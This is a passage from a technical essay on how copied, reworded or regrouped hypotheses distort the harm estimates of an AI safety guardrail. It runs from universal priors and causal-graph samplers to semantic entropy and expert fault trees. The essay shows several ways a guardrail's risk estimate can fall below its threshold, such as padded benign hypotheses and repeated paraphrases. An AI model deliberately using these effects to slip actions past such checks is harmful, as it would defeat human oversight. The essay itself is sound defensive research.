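A prior of this kind can't prevent anyone from listing equivalent programs, but it limits how much weight they have together. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x (its Kolmogorov complexity), and let T(x) be the total weight of all programs that output x. The coding theorem is

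2^−K(x) ≤ T(x) ≤ 2^d × 2^−K(x)

where d is a constant that doesn't depend on x. The left-hand inequality holds because the shortest program is one of those in the total.

To prove the right-hand inequality, we run all programs in parallel and add up the weights of those that have output x so far. This gives a rising estimate of T(x). From such estimates, a fixed program can construct a code that gives every output x a codeword of about −log₂ T(x) bits, so outputs with greater total weight get shorter codewords. The decoder and the codeword together form a program for x, so the length of the shortest program, K(x), is at most −log₂ T(x) plus a constant. Rearranging this gives the inequality.

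The theorem also limits how much weight padding can add. In the folder example, ten irrelevant details doubled the weight of the benign hypothesis. Including variants with eleven details, then twelve and so on, doesn't add the same amount each time, because a program needs extra bits to specify where its details end. The total therefore stays within the bound.

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) uses 2^−K as a "universal prior" over hypotheses, where K is the length in bits of a hypothesis's shortest description, and claims that this prior is invariant to reparameterization and regrouping, up to constant factors. For reparameterization, suppose one 20-bit program converts a harm rate to its logarithm and another converts it back. The shortest descriptions of the two numbers then differ by at most about 20 bits. No Jacobian is involved because the prior gives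 weight to individual computable numbers, not intervals.

Regrouping is more general, because it can combine several possibilities into one or divide one into several. Under a flat prior, the estimated risk changes with the grouping. After 100 harmless restarts, the flat prior gave a risk estimate of 1/102, or 0.0098. If an engineer divides harm into lost data and an outage, a flat prior over the proportions of the three outcomes gives 2/103, or 0.0194. With ten kinds of harm, the estimate is 10/111, or 0.09, and the guardrail rejects a restart that it would otherwise allow.

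Among the usual symmetric priors, only one gives the same estimate under every regrouping. It is equivalent to having no prior observations, so its estimated risk is zero after a single harmless restart. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls such a predictor "unacceptably overconfident".

Hutter's prior avoids this dependence for any grouping of hypotheses that a short program can compute. The total weight of a group is then within a constant factor of the weight of the group's shortest description, for much the same reason as in the coding theorem. But no program can decide in general which hypotheses are equivalent, so Hutter's result doesn't cover merging equivalent hypotheses, which is the grouping a guardrail would most need.

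### When a constant factor matters

Suppose two programming languages describe the benign hypothesis equally briefly, but the second needs ten more bits to describe the dangerous one. Switching to the second language divides the dangerous hypothesis's prior weight by 1,024, which has the same effect as counting 1,024 copies of the benign hypothesis. The average risk for the folder falls from 0.2505 to 0.0015. Four extra bits, half of one typed character, would be enough for the deletion to be allowed.

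Any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a fixed translator, so description lengths in the two languages differ by at most the translator's length. This bound is the standard reassurance, but translators are often much longer than ten bits. Hutter considers constants of about 100 bits reasonable, and a 100-bit difference changes a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about 10^30.

Hutter can tolerate this because he considers prediction over a long sequence. His bound on the total expected error over all time is K(μ) × ln 2, where μ is the true hypothesis. Ten extra bits raise the bound by about 7, which matters little over a century of daily weather forecasts. But a guardrail may make only one decision about a folder, and its first error could be disastrous.

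The preference for short descriptions also affects the estimate directly. Hutter wants a prior under which observing black ravens can confirm that all ravens are black. A flat prior can't do this, because it gives zero weight to any exact proportion. As a first step, he puts half of the weight on "all" and spreads the other half evenly over the possible proportions. If we do the same with "restarts never cause harm", the estimated risk after n harmless restarts is 1 ÷ (n + 2)². After 100 restarts this is about 0.0001, roughly a hundredth of the flat prior's estimate. This may be right for ravens, but the fact that "never" has a short description in most languages isn't evidence that server restarts are harmless.

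In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how badly the choice of language can turn out for AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which plans using a universal prior over all computable environments. For any computable policy, they construct a language in which the simplest environments give zero reward forever after any departure from that policy. The agent follows the policy as long as it expects some reward from doing so, and therefore never tests whether departing would really end its reward. The language is deliberately adversarial, and nobody would choose it on purpose. But the resulting prior is as universal as any other, so universality alone doesn't make a prior safe.

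Bengio and colleagues expect mechanisms for difficult harms to occupy only a small part of the space of causal models under a broad prior, which supports their argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. But a prior that makes harmful mechanisms rare also lowers the Predictor's estimates of harm. How rare they are depends on how many bits it takes to describe them in the chosen language.

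### Why complete independence is out of reach

Each of these remedies still depends on a choice by the designer. Halpern and Koller explain why a better formula would not avoid this. In their main example, we know nothing about an object and want the probability that it is "colorful". The method of maximum entropy picks the most evenly spread distribution that fits what we know. If "colorful" is the only statement in the language, the answer is 1/2. Suppose the language instead contains "red", "blue" and "green", and "colorful" means that at least one is true. Seven of the eight combinations of true and false then include a color, so the answer is 7/8.

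They define the problem using translations that map every event in one language to an event in another. A translation must preserve "or" and "not". One event must also imply another after translation exactly when it did before, so that translating adds no information. An inference method is representation independent if its conclusions stay the same under every such translation.

A representation-independent method can provably conclude very little. If it starts from facts alone, with no probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, it can establish that an event is certain, impossible or somewhere in between, but it can't narrow the probability further.

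The billing dates show why. Suppose the method gave the statement "a program will use the folder next month" a probability p between 0 and 1. One translation maps this statement to "the billing program will run on the first working day", so that statement must also have probability p, as must the matching statement for each of the other 19 days. Another translation maps the original statement to "the billing program will run on one of the 20 days", which must also have probability p. If the program can run on only one day, the probabilities for the 20 days add up to p, so 20 × p = p and p must be zero.

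Methods that start from partial probabilities are slightly less constrained. Halpern and Koller construct a representation-independent method that turns a probability of "at least 1/4" into "at least 1/3", though nobody would want to use it. They also prove that no representation-independent method can assume by default that unrelated statements are independent. That assumption lets us ignore the color of the server's case when we estimate the risk of a restart.

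Ordinary Bayesian conditioning is consistent with these theorems because it starts from a prior. If the priors in two languages give corresponding events the same probability, the posteriors will too. The theorems apply to the earlier step of trying to derive a prior from ignorance alone.

Halpern and Koller consider the reply that this dependence is legitimate because a choice of vocabulary carries information about the world. They partly agree, but object that two agents with different sensors, and so different vocabularies, could disagree about the distance to a tree before either has observed anything, and each would have to change its beliefs if they swapped sensors. The reply seems weaker still for an automated guardrail, whose list of hypotheses may reflect only quirks of the program that generated it.

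### Invariance under chosen changes

They recommend requiring invariance only under reasonable changes of description, such as replacing "colorful" with "red, blue or green", but not "red" with "sparrow". They prove that a method based on conditioning is invariant under a given translation exactly when its priors in the two languages correspond. Equal weights meet this condition if the translation divides every possibility into the same number of parts, which is why copying every hypothesis the same number of times did not change the average.

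A designer may also use a set of priors instead of one. Three designers gave the danger a weight of one quarter, one half or three quarters, depending on which question they asked first. If all three questions are reasonable, the set can contain all three weights, whichever list the system uses. The logs don't change these weights, so the estimated risk of deleting the folder runs from 0.126 to 0.375. Switching lists no longer changes this range, and the guardrail rejects the deletion at every point in it.

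The statistician Peter Walley proposed a similar idea for handling regrouped outcomes. One version keeps every prior equivalent to two imaginary restarts in total, however these are divided among the outcomes. After 100 harmless restarts, the estimated risk lies between 0 and 2/102 (about 0.0196), and dividing harm into ten kinds doesn't change either bound.

The range grows as the designer accepts more translations. Halpern and Koller show that invariance under all of them requires the set of priors to include every prior that avoids probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. For the folder, the estimates would then fill the interval between 0.001 and 0.5, the probabilities of harm under the two hypotheses. A guardrail that used the top of this range would in effect be taking the maximum over the hypotheses.

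## Do learned approximations of the posterior create copies of their own?

No system can list every causal model of a company's servers, so a neural network or a random sampler has to approximate the exact posterior. In the earlier examples, copies could affect the average only through the rule that set the prior weights. An approximation may also favour a hypothesis merely because there are many ways to write, build or store it, even if the designer's prior gives it no extra weight for that.

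The experiments described below dealt with causal graphs, molecules, image labels and answers to questions. None of them estimated the probability that an action would cause harm, so the figures for the folder are calculated rather than measured.

### One model, many programs

In the design that Bengio and colleagues published in 2026, each causal model is both a program and a statement that can be true only in worlds where all the program's equations hold. Equivalent programs can be true together, so rewording a program need not add probability. Suppose programs B₁ and B₂ express the benign account of the folder in different code, and D expresses the dangerous one. If B₁ and B₂ are both true in worlds with a total probability of 0.5, and D is true in the rest, the posterior-averaged risk is 0.2505, as before. The probabilities of the three statements can add up to 1.5 because B₁ and B₂ are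 true in the same worlds.

The definitions permit this overlap but don't enforce it. A program's equations must hold if its statement is true, but they can also hold when it is false. A prior could therefore put B₁, B₂ and D in separate worlds with a probability of one third each, and the average would fall to 0.1673, just as it did with two full-weight benign entries. Something else has to establish that B₁ and B₂ are either both true or both false. Bengio and colleagues say the system must learn this, and refer to a condition called semantic coverage, under which the Predictor does not confidently rule out the intended reading of a query unless the data warrant it. That condition concerns ambiguity within a statement and doesn't establish when two statements are equivalent.

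The two models that derive pounds from kilograms and kilograms from pounds are a harder case. No experiment could distinguish between them, because nobody can change one number while holding the other fixed. The framework treats them as different models because it has no built-in way to express a logical constraint between variables. A system could learn to merge this pair, but it could not safely merge every pair that differs only in the direction of an arrow. For example, an arrow's direction can also show whether the billing program reads the folder or writes to it, and the danger of deletion depends on which it does.

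We can also turn the simplicity prior's weights on programs into probabilities of worlds in more than one way. If B₁ takes 20 bits and B₂ takes 21, we could give the worlds they share a weight of 2^−20 by counting only the shortest program, or 2^−20 + 2^−21, which is 50% more, by counting both. Counting only the shortest program removes the effect of copies, but that program's length still depends on the programming language.

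Copies could also return in the design's slower mode, where a component called the Explainer proposes a few unobserved statements that bear on a query, and the system averages the Predictor's answers over their possible truth values. With an exact posterior, the choice of proposals could not bias the result, because for any statement z

P(harm) = P(z) × P(harm | z) + P(not z) × P(harm | not z)

A learned Predictor will satisfy this equation only approximately. Suppose it computes a risk of 0.2505 from a statement about whether the billing program uses the folder, but 0.02 from a statement about whether the company retired an old program. If the Explainer generates each statement equally often, the average is 0.135. If it generates nine rewordings of the statement about retirement for every one about billing, the average is 0.043 and the guardrail allows the deletion. Bengio and colleagues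 recommend testing whether the Predictor's answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. This would detect a Predictor that answers reworded queries differently, but not an Explainer that repeatedly generates rewordings of the same statement.

### Causal graphs that fit several orderings

Methods that learn causal models from data often represent each model as a graph, with an arrow from every cause to its effect and no loops. Three variables allow 25 such graphs and five allow 29,281, so checking them all soon becomes impossible. A common shortcut is to sample orderings of the variables. An ordering fits a graph if every cause comes before its effects. Each graph has a score, its prior times its likelihood, and a computer can quickly add up the scores of all the graphs that fit one ordering. The sampler draws orderings in proportion to these totals, then draws a graph that fits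 the chosen ordering.

A graph that fits several orderings has several chances to be sampled. The table shows what happens with three variables when all graphs have the same score, so each should have a probability of 0.04.

| Graph | Number of such graphs | Orderings that fit each | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 1 | 6 | 0.125 |
| One arrow | 6 | 3 | 0.063 |
| Fork (A ← B → C) | 3 | 2 | 0.042 |
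| Two causes of one effect (A → B ← C) | 3 | 2 | 0.042 |
| Chain (A → B → C) | 6 | 1 | 0.021 |
| Three arrows | 6 | 1 | 0.021 |

Kuipers and Moffa (2015), in *Partition MCMC for Inference on Acyclic Digraphs*, note that the average number of orderings per graph grows exponentially with the number of variables. Their formula gives an average of about 1,500 for 20 variables, although some graphs fit only one ordering.

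Eaton and Murphy (2012) point out in *Bayesian structure learning using dynamic programming and MCMC* that more data need not help. The chain and the fork imply the same statistical relations among A, B and C, so passive observation can never separate them, and the fork keeps its double weight. Let A be the folder, B the billing program and C the billing reports. In the chain, the program reads the folder to produce the reports, so deleting the folder is dangerous. Deleting it is harmless in the fork, where the program writes to both the folder and the reports, and in the reversed chain, where the program copies finished reports into the folder. With equal weight on the three graphs, the average risk is 0.167. Sampling through orderings reduces the dangerous graph's share from one third to one quarter, and the average risk to 0.126.

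The gap can become much larger. Suppose ten files and programs form a row, with the folder at one end and the reports at the other. Ten graphs fit the observations equally well, one for each item in the row that all the arrows could lead away from. Deletion spoils the reports only if the arrows start at the folder. The ten graphs fit 512 orderings in total, and the graph that starts at the folder fits only one of them. Weighting the graphs equally gives an average risk of 0.0509, and the guardrail rejects the deletion. Weighting each graph by the number of orderings it fits gives 0.0020.

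The ordering weights would be correct if the true graph had been generated by shuffling the variables and then tossing a coin for each possible arrow. Kuipers and Moffa accept that the weighting amounts to a prior on orderings. But Eaton and Murphy say that people chose this prior for technical convenience, which is a poor reason to believe that a folder is safe. Giving every graph equal weight can also be disputed, because larger sets of observationally equivalent graphs then get more total weight. Kuipers and Moffa estimate this overcounting at a factor of about four, regardless of the number of variables.

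The obvious correction is to divide each sampled graph's weight by the number of orderings it fits. *Partial Order MCMC for Structure Discovery in Bayesian Networks* (2012) describes a correction of this kind that Ellis and Wong proposed in 2008. Counting the orderings exactly is computationally very hard, so Ellis and Wong counted only the ones they had sampled. Eaton and Murphy object that this count is also biased, because the sampled orderings come from the posterior instead of the full set of orderings. They prefer to use the ordering method only to suggest graphs, and then accept or reject each one according to the intended prior.

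Kuipers and Moffa avoid the count by sorting variables into layers. The top layer holds every variable without a cause, and each later layer holds the variables left without a cause once the layers above it are removed. Each graph has exactly one such arrangement, so the sampler represents it only once. However, the search is slower. On housing data with 14 variables, three of four runs of the layered sampler came close to the best-scoring graph within 60,000 steps. The ordering sampler found that graph in all four of its longer, 150,000-step runs, but seemed to spend too much time in one range of lower scores.

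Recent methods still use orderings. In *Effective Bayesian Causal Inference via Structural Marginalisation and Autoregressive Orders*, Toth, Knoll and colleagues (2024) train a model to propose orderings, then average the predicted effects of interventions over the resulting causal models, which is close to what a guardrail would do. In *Leveraging heterogeneity for identifiability*, Chang and Taskin (2026) sample orderings to learn several related graphs at once. Any prior on orderings implies a prior on graphs, and a designer who borrowed such a method would have to work out what that implied prior is.

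### Generative flow networks and symmetry

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which Bengio helped to develop, are neural networks that build an object step by step. They are trained to produce each object with a probability proportional to a score called its reward. If the objects are causal models and the reward is the prior times the likelihood, the network samples from the posterior.

A GFlowNet can sample objects with the wrong probabilities when different steps lead to the same object. Suppose a graph has a central node with two identical neighbours. Attaching a new node to either neighbour gives the same graph, so the probability of reaching that graph is the sum of the probabilities of both steps. Ma, Bengio and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* that the usual training ignores this, and Kim, Lee and Oh (2025) derived the size of the error in *Symmetry-Aware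 GFlowNets*. A symmetry of a graph is a relabelling of its nodes that leaves the graph unchanged, and leaving every label alone counts as one. Without a correction, a network that builds graphs node by node samples a graph with s symmetries as if its reward had been divided by s.

In the simplest test by Kim and colleagues, a network connected six identical nodes and received a reward of 1 for any connected graph. There are 112 such graphs, so the rewards add up to 112. The uncorrected network learned a total of 26,706, almost exactly the number of connected graphs on six *numbered* nodes (26,704), so it was in effect treating each numbering as a separate hypothesis. A graph with no symmetry can be numbered in 720 distinct ways. The graph that joins every node to every other can be numbered in only one, so the network produced it about 240 times less often than it should have. After Kim and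 colleagues adjusted the rewards for symmetry, the learned total was 112 and all the graphs were equally probable.

The opposite error can occur when a network assembles molecules from ready-made pieces. A symmetric piece offers several equivalent points of attachment, and the uncorrected network uses it too often. A sample of 5,000 molecules contained 5,220 copies of cyclohexane, a ring of six carbon atoms, without the correction and 1,042 with it.

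This matters less for causal models in which every part has a name. Swapping the billing program with the backup program gives a different graph, so there is no symmetry to miscount. But a hypothesis may contain unnamed parts. Suppose the dangerous hypothesis is that four interchangeable, unidentified programs read the folder, and the benign hypothesis has no symmetries. The four programs can be relabeled in 24 ways, so an uncorrected node-by-node network would divide the odds of danger by 24, and the average would fall from 0.2505 to 0.021.

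Kim and colleagues warn that if the evaluation also ignores equivalent steps, the network's estimated probabilities may still correlate with the rewards while its samples are biased, so an ordinary check could miss the bias. They correct it by counting symmetries, which caused no significant delay in their experiments. This correction can't help with two programs that behave alike but have different structures, because the symmetries of one program's graph can't be used to identify the other program.

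### The same function with different weights

A neural network can also express uncertainty through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each setting of the weights then acts as a hypothesis, but many settings compute the same function. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, give an example with two weights:

output = w₁ × max(w₂ × input, 0)

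Doubling w₂ and halving w₁ changes nothing, so a single function corresponds to a whole curve of settings.

The Laplace approximation, a popular method, fits a bell curve around the trained weights. The bell curve's width depends on how quickly the fit to the data worsens as the weights change, and this rate varies along the curve of weight settings that produce identical outputs. So two networks with identical outputs can have different uncertainty estimates.

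Suppose the network above has learned from one measurement, an output of 1 for an input of 1, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10. Harm occurs if the true output for that input exceeds 10. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) gives a formula for the width of the prior that the standard procedure selects for this network. If both weights are 1, the procedure (with the usual linear approximation of the output) gives a probability of harm of 0.017. If w₂ is 4 and w₁ is 1/4, it gives 0.15. A harm limit of 0.05 would allow the action in the first case and reject it in the second.

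Pal and Rai tested the effect on a larger network that classifies pictures of clothing. They rescaled its weights to make 20 versions with the same outputs, then fitted the approximation to each. The probabilities predicted by the fitted approximations differed by up to 0.262 between versions. Accuracy stayed at about 87%, so a test of accuracy would hardly have revealed the problem.

Rescaling also changed the estimated marginal likelihood, which determines how much weight each model gets when a system averages over models. In a comparison of two networks on another set of images, the corrected method gave the narrower one the higher estimate. When Pal and Rai rescaled the narrower network more strongly than the wider one, the standard method gave the wider one the higher estimate in 19.8% of comparisons at a moderate rescaling strength and in all of them at a higher strength.

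Their correction first rescales every unit to a standard ratio of incoming to outgoing weights. The 20 versions then agree to about one part in a million. The ratio is a matter of choice, and different ratios give different calibration errors, from 0.039 to 0.056 in the clothing test. As with Jeffreys' prior, using a convention makes the versions agree but doesn't guarantee accuracy. In tests on networks with normalization layers, which keep the scale of the weights stable, training had already brought the weights close to the standard form, so the correction barely changed the predictions.

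*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) argues that the Laplace marginal likelihood does not depend on the coordinates, which seems to conflict with this. Its claim holds if one transforms the whole calculation using the Jacobian, as with the density of harm rates. Pal and Rai's networks differ because the standard procedure sets a new bell-shaped prior around zero for each version, much like declaring a new flat prior each time.

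Roy and colleagues call it impractical to add up the probability of all equivalent settings. They instead replace the bell curve with a random walk that measures each step by how much it changes the outputs on the training data. Mishandling equivalent settings can evidently greatly reduce accuracy. On handwritten digits, the walk classified 98.7% of test images correctly, compared with 14.6% when weights were sampled from the ordinary bell curve and 92.6% for a version that also approximates the network by a linear function.

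This walk might still be wrong for a guardrail. It treats settings as equivalent if a continuous path connects them along which the outputs on the training data never change. The two hypotheses about the folder agree on every log entry so far, so they would be treated as one if the network could shift smoothly between them. Roy and colleagues also describe a second walk that moves only among settings that agree on the training data, so it shows no uncertainty there but can show some elsewhere. The second walk seems closer to what a guardrail needs, although their main experiments use the first, which beat both alternatives at recognizing unfamiliar images.

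### Grouping paraphrases

When a language model writes the hypotheses, the copies are paraphrases. Researchers have dealt with these mainly in order to measure how unsure a model is of its answer. The best-known method is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. As *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the method samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. It then computes

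entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the probability of a group. Suppose a model gives ten differently worded explanations of the silent logs. Eight mean that nothing uses the folder, and two mean that the billing program does. Treating each wording as a separate outcome gives an entropy of 2.30, the highest possible for ten answers. Grouping them by meaning gives 0.50.

Grouping, like any merging that adds up weights, can help a thresholded maximum but leaves the posterior average unchanged. If the model wrote eight benign explanations only because harmlessness is easier to rephrase, the groups need new weights. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes one way to get them, called Self-Assessment, which presents the groups as options in a multiple-choice question and takes the probability the model gives each option as its weight. Each meaning then appears once, however many wordings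 it had, though the model may still misjudge which option is right.

All of this depends on forming the right groups. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared several grouping methods with a human rater's groups. Two versions of the mutual-implication test and one method based on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on measures where 1 means perfect agreement. Strict groups also require that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C, which often fails for near-copies.

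Newer methods relax this or measure similarity differently. Kernel language entropy replaces the groups with weighted links between answers. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) lets an answer belong partly to several groups, and *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) forms groups from distances between embeddings, so that paraphrases don't count as independent outcomes. Closeness in meaning could mislead a guardrail. "The program reads the folder" and "the program writes to the folder" share nearly all their words and may well have similar embeddings, but only one makes deletion dangerous.

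A small sample can also miss a meaning. If a dangerous explanation has a probability of 0.05, ten sampled answers will leave it out about 60% of the time. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* reports that the usual estimates of semantic entropy are too low, and that estimating the number of distinct meanings can correct them. A designer can infer from the corrected figure that some explanation is probably missing, but not how much harm that explanation would predict.

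## How large has the effect been where it was measured?

Ten benign copies were enough to reverse the decision in the invented folder example. Researchers have also measured how much an estimate moves when a list of models or categories changes. They rarely changed only the list, so it takes care to tell which of the four changes each study shows.

### Extra models in psychology experiments

FitzGerald and colleagues measured what they call model dilution in experiments where different people may use different strategies. The standard analysis estimates what share of people each model describes. Its usual prior treats every model on the list as if one imaginary participant had already used it. If all N real participants clearly follow the same model and the list holds K models, the estimated share for that model is

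(N + 1) ÷ (N + K)

The correct share is 1, but with 50 participants the formula gives 0.93 for a list of five models, 0.73 for twenty and 0.34 for a hundred.

FitzGerald and colleagues simulated 50 participants who repeatedly chose between two options with drifting chances of reward. They compared five models, which differed mainly in how fast the participant learned. Their remedy averages over shorter lists of models as well as the full list, and gives more weight to lists that explain the data better. It was more accurate than the full list alone when some models described none of the participants, most clearly when a single model had produced all the data. The full list alone was slightly more accurate when each model described at least one participant.

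FitzGerald and colleagues also reanalysed two real experiments. In one, 79 adults had to infer hidden sequences, and five models differed in the length of sequence that people considered. The three least successful models had a combined share of 0.13 with the full list and 0.03 with the remedy. In the other experiment, with 45 participants and three models, no share changed by more than about 0.01. They attributed the small differences to short lists and many participants. In both experiments, the remedy better predicted the behaviour of participants left out of the analysis, which suggests that the full list had given the weak models too much.

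These extra entries each add their own weight, but they aren't copies, because they predict different behaviour. The data can count against a poor model, but they can't count against a copy of a good model without also counting against the original. Copies could therefore distort the estimate more than these entries do.

Dilution doesn't always make a guardrail less safe. In the experiment with 79 adults, the remedy reduced the share of the model with the shortest sequence from 0.05 to 0.01. If that model had predicted harm with probability 0.5 and the others had predicted none, the average risk would have fallen from 0.025 to 0.005. A guardrail with a harm limit of 0.01 would then have rejected the action under the full list but allowed it under the remedy. Extra entries take weight from the leading hypothesis and leave some with those behind it, so the effect on safety depends on which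 hypotheses predict harm.

### Growth regressions

*Model Priors Revisited* (Moser and Hofmarcher, 2014) compared priors in a dispute about economic growth in Africa. The forecasts agreed across priors, but the inclusion probabilities differed. An earlier version, with full tables, appears in *Macroeconomic Applications of Bayesian Model Averaging* (Moser, 2015). The data contain 24 possible influences on growth, an indicator for sub-Saharan countries, and 24 interactions that allow each influence to have a different effect in those countries. Including or excluding each of these 49 variables gives about 560 trillion regressions.

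The table shows the posterior probability that a variable belongs in the regression under three of the priors. George's prior, labeled random-data, divides weight among similar models. The strong heredity prior rules out any model that includes an interaction but omits either of the variables it combines.

| Variable | Equal weight per model | Random-data prior | Strong heredity prior |
|---|---|---|---|
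| Income in 1960 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Africa × mining | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Life expectancy in 1960 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Mining | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| British colony | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.97 |

To compare the forecasts, Moser and Hofmarcher removed some countries at random, predicted their growth from the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. With twenty countries removed, the average log scores under the three priors were between 3.408 and 3.423 in absolute value, with reported standard errors of about 0.12.

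Most of the change in the inclusion probabilities comes from the heredity prior, which removes hypotheses rather than copying, splitting or re-expressing them. Nearly every regression that fits well includes the interaction between Africa and mining. The prior forbids including this interaction without also including Africa and mining separately, so their inclusion probabilities rise to 0.97 and 0.96.

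The random-data prior, the one designed to correct for near-copies, moved none of the 49 probabilities by more than 0.12. This seems to me the more relevant number for a guardrail, and it is fairly reassuring. But it is an imperfect measure of the correction's effect, because the version Moser describes also penalizes regressions with many variables and compares each regression only with its neighbours, not with the whole list.

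Equal weight per regression also favors regressions that include about half the variables, and a correction for near-copies may not remove this effect. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* counts the regressions in a different growth dataset, with 67 variables. There are about 870 million ways to choose seven variables and 1.4 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 33. With equal weights, an economist who has no opinion about how many variables influence growth in effect treats 33 as about 16 billion times as probable as seven.

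The growth forecasts were stable because regressions with different variables can still make similar predictions. Hypotheses about an intervention may disagree far more. The same survey reports a 2012 analysis of capital punishment by Durlauf and colleagues, in which the estimated number of lives saved per execution ranged from −63.6 to 20.9, depending on the assumptions. Moving a tenth of the weight from one end of this range to the other would change the average by more than eight lives per execution. The range comes from real differences between the models, not from how they were listed, but it shows that a change in weights too small to matter for a growth forecast could matter a great deal for a decision about an intervention.

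Measurements that isolate the effect of reparameterization are harder to find in applied work. *Quantifying the Quark-Gluon Plasma* (Everett, 2021) estimates how easily the hot matter produced in collisions of heavy nuclei flows. The estimates were very sensitive to prior assumptions at high temperatures, where the data provide little information. This fits the earlier finding that the prior matters most where informative observations are few. However, one of the comparisons is between a more informed and a less informed prior, so it changes the information in the prior and not only the coordinate.

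### Climate models that share code

Climate scientists routinely deal with near-copies of models. Projections of future warming combine results from dozens of models, and many of these share code because one centre submits several versions or another borrows a component. The traditional average weights each model equally. If three versions of one model project 5 °C of warming and an unrelated model projects 3 °C, the average is 4.5 °C. It would be 4 °C if the three versions together counted as one model.

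A widely used scheme gives model i a weight proportional to

exp(−(D_i/σ_D)²) ÷ [1 + Σ exp(−(S_ij/σ_S)²)]

Here D_i is the model's distance from observations, S_ij is its distance from another model j, and the sum runs over all the other models. The two σ values set how quickly the weight changes with each distance. The numerator is larger for models closer to observations, and the denominator is larger for models that resemble others. An exact copy has S_ij = 0 and adds 1 to the denominator, while a very different model adds almost nothing. With k exact copies, each gets 1/k of the weight that a single version would get, so the copies share that weight instead of adding to it.

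It also works in a case where George's distance formula fails. Given one dangerous hypothesis and k copies of each of two distinct benign ones, with the three kinds far apart, each kind gets a third of the weight for every k.

In 2020, Lukas Brunner and colleagues applied this scheme to the latest generation of models. In a very-high-emissions scenario, the average projected warming by the end of the century, relative to 1995–2014, fell from 4.1 to 3.7 °C, and their likely range narrowed by 13%. In a low-emissions scenario, the average fell by 0.1 °C and the range narrowed by 24%.

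These figures reflect both parts of the formula, and the performance part explains the fall in the average. Some of the models that projected the most warming had simulated the past badly and so received little weight. Estimates should change in response to such evidence. The 0.4 °C figure therefore doesn't measure how much copies alone change a projection.

The scheme measures the distance between models by comparing what they simulate, usually for the present or past climate. It would therefore treat the billing hypothesis as another copy of the benign one, as George's distance formula does when it compares only predicted data. Climate scientists can reduce this problem by comparing many variables from physical models whose history they know. The problem would matter more for a guardrail, because someone who receives a list of generated hypotheses may know nothing about where they came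 from.

### Branches missing from a fault tree

The weights in a risk analysis often come from people's judgements. An expert may be asked, for example, to give a probability for each branch of a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how much these judgements depend on what the diagram shows.

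In an experiment described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), college students read that a car sometimes fails to start and delays a trip, then estimated how many of every 100 such delays each cause accounted for. One group saw a tree with branches for six named causes and a category called "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. A third group saw those three branches but not the ones for the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. All the students read that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility.

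Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of delays to other problems. For the second group, this category also had to cover the three missing branches, so it should have risen to 46.8%, but it only doubled to roughly 16%. The first group had assigned 39 percentage points to the missing branches, and the second group shifted about 31 of these to the three causes still shown. In a second experiment, students who saw a shortened tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start for any reason.

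A guardrail could make the same error with a category such as "some other danger". Suppose the unlisted causes lead to harm with probability 0.15 and the listed ones are harmless. If the unlisted causes get their correct weight of 0.468, the average risk is 0.070. If they get a weight of 0.156, it is 0.023, which is below a harm limit of 0.05.

Merging several branches into one category reverses a refinement and should leave their total weight unchanged, but the students gave the merged category much less weight than its parts. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees*, a reprint of the 1978 paper, also tested the opposite change and found that people considered a branch more important when they saw it as two separate branches. A shared-weight split would have kept the total the same, but people seem to have behaved partly as a count-based prior would and given some extra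 weight to the extra entry.

Slovic and colleagues repeated the experiment with car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average, and found them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. A student who knows little about cars might reasonably infer that an unlisted cause is rare, because people who draw diagrams usually include the main causes, but that inference is harder to defend in a professional. Expertise probably does help somewhat. In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, although they still didn't adjust fully for what was missing.

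### Equal shares for whatever is listed

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, showed that the wording of a question can have a similar effect even without a diagram. They asked about the same event in two ways. One question was how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week, which suggests two possibilities (it will or it won't) and a starting probability of 1/2. The other was how likely it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities and a starting probability of 1/7.

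In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman collected the original numbers and repeated four of the studies. Among the original participants, 49% gave exactly the equal share when the wording suggested a separate possibility for each day or candidate, compared with 19% when it suggested only two possibilities. The effect also appeared when people had some relevant information. In one study, they read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the applicant's chance of getting the job. The median answer was 0.40 with the two-way wording and 0.23 with the wording that brought the other applicants to mind.

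The original study that involved a decision found a weaker result. Participants chose between two options, and some received a real reward. When the wording made the riskier option seem like an even chance, 23% of 74 people chose it, compared with 11% of 70 people when the wording didn't.

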